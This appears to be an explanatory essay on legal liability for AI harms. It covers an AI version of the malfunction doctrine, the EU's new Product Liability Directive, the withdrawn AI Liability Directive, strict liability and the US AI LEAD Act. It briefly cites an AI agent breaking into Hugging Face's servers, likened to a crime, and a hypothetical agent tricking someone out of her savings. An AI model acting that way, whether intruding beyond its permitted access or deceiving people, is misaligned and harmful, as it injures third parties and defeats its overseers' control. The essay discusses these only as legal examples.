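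The traditional rule, which infers negligence from the accident itself, doesn't suit most chatbot injuries. Barrels seldom fall from a well-run warehouse, but even a carefully tested model sometimes gives a bad answer, so one bad answer is weak evidence that the developer was careless.

Ramakrishnan proposes a version for AI based on the malfunction doctrine in product liability. Under that doctrine, a jury may infer a defect from the way a product failed, without evidence of the specific flaw. Some states accept this more readily than Texas did in Ledesma's case. Ramakrishnan would let juries infer negligence in a similar way in two situations:

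- The model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong.
- The model clearly falls short of the safety that people can legitimately expect.

In either situation, the injured person could take her case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury would not have to find in her favour, and the developer could try to show that it had been careful.

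The Hugging Face break-in fits the first situation, since a person who used stolen credentials to enter a company's servers would be committing a crime. The woman with the two medicines would have to rely on the second. If the leaflets in both boxes warn against the combination, a jury could reasonably expect a chatbot that answers medical questions to have that information. If the only warning is in an obscure journal article, her claim is much weaker.

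Ramakrishnan would also extend negligence to more kinds of harm. If an AI agent tricked someone out of her savings, her loss would be purely financial, which negligence usually doesn't cover. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should allow such claims, and claims for emotional harm, when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong.

Juries will sometimes hold careful developers liable under this rule, which is unfair, but developers can still have a financial reason to be careful. Suppose that the $10 million of testing in the worked example finds the problem 80 percent of the time, and that victims win half their cases whether or not the developer tested. A developer that skips the tests expects to pay $20 million. One that runs them spends $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of facing the same expected $20 million, for an expected total of $14 million. Testing therefore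 saves money even though the jury can't tell a careful developer from a careless one. If the tests found the problem only half the time, the expected total would be $20 million and the developer would gain nothing by testing. It is therefore most important for juries to recognise careful developers when the available tests are unreliable.

A jury may infer that records a developer withholds are unfavorable to it, which gives a careful developer a reason to disclose them. A careless developer can still withhold its records for as long as the court allows, or settle before trial.

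### The EU's new product liability law

The EU is about to apply stronger rules than these. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the EU market or put into service from 9 December 2026. (The original wording would have started a day later, but the EU corrected it in May.)

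The 1985 law will still apply to older products, including models released before that date. But the directive's recitals, which are numbered explanations that help courts interpret it, treat a substantial modification as a new release. Under recital 40, a software update can count as a substantial modification, and so can changes from an AI system's continuous learning. A developer that puts a very different model behind its existing app next spring would probably bring the app under the new law.

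A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that less than four months before the deadline, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve other states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the German rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

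In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law.

Article 4 of the directive lists software as a product, while US courts are still arguing about whether it is one. Recital 13 specifically mentions AI systems and says software counts whether people run it on their own devices or reach it over the internet. A free chatbot is covered if a company offers it commercially. Open-source software developed and shared outside any business is exempt, but a company that builds it into its own product is liable for defects in that software.

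A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. Under recital 32, a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

Under the directive, individuals can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, invasions of privacy or discrimination, although other laws may. Businesses can't claim for their own losses. The directive therefore wouldn't help a job applicant with a complaint like Derek Mobley's against Workday, or a company whose servers an AI agent had broken into.

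### The two medicines under the new rules

Suppose that the woman who took the two medicines lives in Munich, and that a US developer released the chatbot's model in January 2027. She has her saved conversation and hospital records, and she sues the developer in a German court.

The developer may first argue that the claimant is complaining about information, not a product. Recital 13 excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's highest court decided a similar case under the 1985 law. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

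The woman can reply that the chatbot's own software produced the answer that hurt her, whereas the newspaper only printed a columnist's horseradish advice. Recital 13 also recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". Her argument seems the better one, but German courts may need years to settle the question. If they reject her argument, the rest of the directive won't help her.

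#### Getting the developer's files

Under Article 9, she has to present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. Her conversation, her hospital records and a few tests in which the chatbot repeats the mistake should be enough. The court must then order the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate.

Recital 42 justifies this rule by citing an "asymmetry of information" between manufacturers and the people their products injure. It also deals with some of the practical problems the news publishers had with OpenAI. A court can make the developer compile its existing evidence into a new document, such as a table of every medical test it ran on the model. If the evidence is technical, the court can require the developer to present it in a form the claimant can understand.

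This will be a large change in countries where plaintiffs have had little right to see defendants' documents. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government has acknowledged that the directive goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents.

If the developer calls a test report a trade secret, the court has to weigh the developer's interest in secrecy against her need for the report. It can order disclosure but limit who reads the report, close parts of the hearing or allow only redacted copies. Under recital 45, the court should consider the harm that imposing or refusing such limits could do to either side. Under Article 9, it must also consider the interests of third parties, such as other users whose conversations are in the files. By contrast, the only risk of disclosure considered under Cen and colleagues' test for US judges is the risk to the developer.

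Article 9 applies only after she has sued, so it doesn't help her decide whether to sue. It covers evidence that the developer has, not tests that it never ran. The developer can also ask for her evidence, which might include her medical history and her other conversations with the chatbot.

#### Presuming a defect

Article 10 starts from the usual rule that she must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume that the chatbot was defective in any of these situations:

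1. The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires.
2. She shows that the chatbot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
3. She shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use.
4. Even after disclosure, she faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect, and she shows that a defect is likely.

The first presumption is stricter than the US rule on lost records because it doesn't require intent, so the developer can't avoid it by saying that the report was misplaced. But if the developer never tested the model on medical questions, there is no report to disclose and this presumption doesn't apply.

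For the second presumption, she would need a safety rule about the kind of harm she suffered. The EU's AI Act mainly requires developers of the most capable models to deal with large-scale risks, so breaking those duties probably wouldn't count. Recital 46 gives an example for other products. If the law requires a product to log how it operates and it doesn't, the court must presume a defect, so a company can't protect itself by keeping no logs.

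Recital 46 gives an exploding glass bottle, much like the one that injured Gladys Escola, as an example of an obvious malfunction. A chatbot's wrong answer is less obvious because it can look just like a correct one. The developer may also argue that it warned users about mistakes, but under recital 31, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

The fourth presumption is probably the claimant's best chance. Recital 48 includes machine learning among the technologies that can make proof excessively difficult. She has to argue that her difficulties are excessive, but she doesn't have to prove that they are, explain how the model works or show why its workings make her case harder.

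She then has to show only that a defect is likely. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 65 percent chance that the chatbot was defective. According to Recital 48, national courts often require a high degree of probability. If the court requires 90 percent, she would normally lose, but with the presumption she wins on this point unless the developer disproves the defect. The presumption would matter less in the United States, where 65 percent is already enough in an ordinary civil case.

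Finland and Sweden have proposed wording less demanding than "excessive difficulties", according to Reed Smith. The directive doesn't clearly allow this, because it generally forbids member states from setting stricter or looser rules than its own.

She also has to show that the defect caused her injury. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes under Article 10 that it caused her injury if the injury is typical of that defect. A harmful reaction between two medicines is a typical result of being told that they are safe together. The court can also presume causation under the fourth rule if she shows that it is likely.

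#### The developer's defences

The developer can rebut each of these presumptions. It might show that the version she used gave the right answer in 100,000 similar conversations, which would make a defect less likely. It might also show that her doctor had prescribed both medicines before she asked the chatbot about them, in which case the answer may not have caused her injury.

Under Article 11, the developer can also avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. Recital 52 sets a high standard, because the court considers the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, not what this developer knew. If the chatbot gives the dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 medical conversations, a test of 30,000 conversations would probably have revealed it, so the defence should fail. The developer would have a better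 case if the model failed only in a type of conversation that no researcher had thought of testing.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can still update it after launch, so the model remains within its control. If a university laboratory discovers the problem six months after launch and the woman takes the medicines a month later, the developer will struggle to use this defence. It also can't escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect.

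Member states can restrict the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products.

If another company had adapted the model for a pharmacy and both companies were liable, the woman could claim the full amount from either one and leave them to divide the cost. She has three years to sue, starting when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and which company is responsible. She therefore doesn't automatically lose her claim if she learns only later that AI played a part, but the claim normally expires ten years after the product's release.

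### What the directive doesn't reveal

Careful developers will sometimes have to pay under the directive, as the EU intended. A developer might spend a year testing medical answers, miss a harmful one that a longer test would have found, and owe the injured person as much as a developer that tested nothing would. The testing would still save the careful developer money by preventing other injuries.

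Small companies may find this harder to bear. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, Parliament proposed exempting small software makers whenever another company would be liable for the damage. The final text only allows a company that uses a small maker's software to agree not to seek repayment from that maker. An injured person can still sue the small maker.

The second objection is stronger. The court has to decide whether the chatbot was safe enough, not why the developer released it. If a manager had cut the testing from two months to a week, the claimant's lawyers might find messages about it in the disclosed files, but they could win without them. A developer with especially damaging messages could refuse to disclose them, accept the presumption of a defect and pay the claimant. If the claim were for $2 million, the developer might consider that a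 small price for keeping the messages secret. Recital 43 leaves any further penalty for refusing to national law.

Refusing disclosure could cost the developer more if other victims could rely on the first judgment. Under recital 30, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Everyone who used the same version of a chatbot used the same model, so they have a good argument that the recital should apply to them. If all 20 victims in the worked example won because of the first ruling, refusing disclosure in that case would cost the developer $40 million instead of $2 million. It isn't clear, though, whether a defect that a court only presumed counts as proven.

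Member states must also publish final product liability judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, and the European Commission will collect them in a public database. A developer can keep a case out of the database by settling or by not appealing.

### The law that the EU withdrew

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, on the same day in September 2022. It covered fault-based claims, which the product directive leaves to national law. It would have let a court order the provider of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence, even before a lawsuit, if the provider had refused the injured person's request. If the provider disobeyed, the court would have presumed that it had broken its duty of care. Once the injured person had established a relevant fault, the court could in some cases also have presumed that the fault led to the AI system's harmful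 output.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the EU more competitive.

The withdrawal mattered most to people the product directive doesn't help. Someone who believes an AI system wrongly rejected her job application, or a business that lost money because of an AI system, has to rely on national rules, usually without any special help in getting evidence. The withdrawn law would have given people a way to see evidence before deciding whether to sue. It was also more likely than the directive to reveal how a developer had decided on a release, because a claim about fault requires the court to examine what the developer did.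 However, its disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and many uses of a general chatbot might not have qualified.

Members of the European Parliament debated in October 2026 whether to bring the rules back. Stanciuc reports that the socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. But the Act gives injured people no right to compensation, so it isn't a substitute for the withdrawn rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a new liability law to cover testing and development as well.

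*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) also discusses harm during testing and includes an interview with the socialist member Brando Benifei about the withdrawal. Under Article 11 of the product directive, a manufacturer can escape liability for harm like the Hugging Face break-in by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. Even if OpenAI's agents had been on sale in the EU, Hugging Face couldn't have claimed, because it is a company.

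### Strict liability without a defect

The EU describes its rule as liability without fault, but the injured person still has to prove a defect or rely on a presumption. A stronger rule would make the developer pay for any harm its model causes. US law already applies this kind of rule to abnormally dangerous activities. For example, a company that blasts with dynamite has to pay if the explosion cracks a neighbour's wall, however careful the company was.

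Ramakrishnan cites two scholars who would apply strict liability to AI. Renee Henson defends it for catastrophic harms, though a rule limited to catastrophes wouldn't help the woman with the two medicines. Gabriel Weil would combine strict liability with punitive damages.

The case for a broader rule is that it would make most of the missing evidence unnecessary. The woman would have to prove only that the chatbot's answer caused her injury, and she could do much of that with her conversation and hospital records. Her suit would cost less, and she would be more likely to win.

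Strict liability also gives developers a good reason to test, even though it ignores how careful they were. In the case where $10 million of testing finds the problem only half the time, a developer that skips the tests pays $40 million if every victim wins. A developer that runs them expects to pay $30 million, which is $10 million for testing plus half of the $40 million. When juries inferred negligence at random, the two developers expected to pay the same amount.

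The liability rule also affects whether a company releases a model at all. A developer liable only for negligence doesn't pay for harm that occurs despite reasonable care, so it may release a model worth $30 million that will do $40 million of unavoidable harm. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for that harm and so wouldn't release the model.

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it accounts better for benefits the developer doesn't receive. Suppose the same model also brings $50 million of benefits to people who don't pay for it, such as patients whose doctors use it to find better treatments. The benefits would total $80 million, twice the harm, but the developer wouldn't release the model because it would receive $30 million and pay $40 million. A court in a negligence case could consider all $80 million when deciding whether the release was reasonable.

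This is a good argument against strict liability for every harm from a general-purpose model, but it assumes that courts can estimate the benefits and find out whether the developer was careful. The injured person often can't prove carelessness, and Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule reduces that problem only when the model's behaviour is plainly wrong.

The second objection applies most strongly to strict liability. Because liability would no longer depend on how careful the developer was, a judge could refuse a request for its test plans or staff messages as irrelevant. Victims would receive more money, but the public might learn less about releases than it does from negligence suits.

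Ramakrishnan worries that any form of liability can lead to secrecy, because fear of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He concludes that lawsuits alone are "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and calls for the government or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate and reduce their models' risks.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill, which will lapse if it is still pending when the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

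The act would let injured people anywhere in the country base a case on the chatbot itself. The families suing OpenAI in California would not have had to argue over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. But injured people would probably still need discovery to show that a safer design was possible.

Some scholars oppose laws of this kind. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that legislators can't predict how a technology will develop, and that the largest companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them. He would leave most new problems to general law, such as tort and contract, which judges can adapt case by case. Judges could develop Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule this way, without an act of Congress. But they can do so only in the cases people bring, and some people can't afford to sue.
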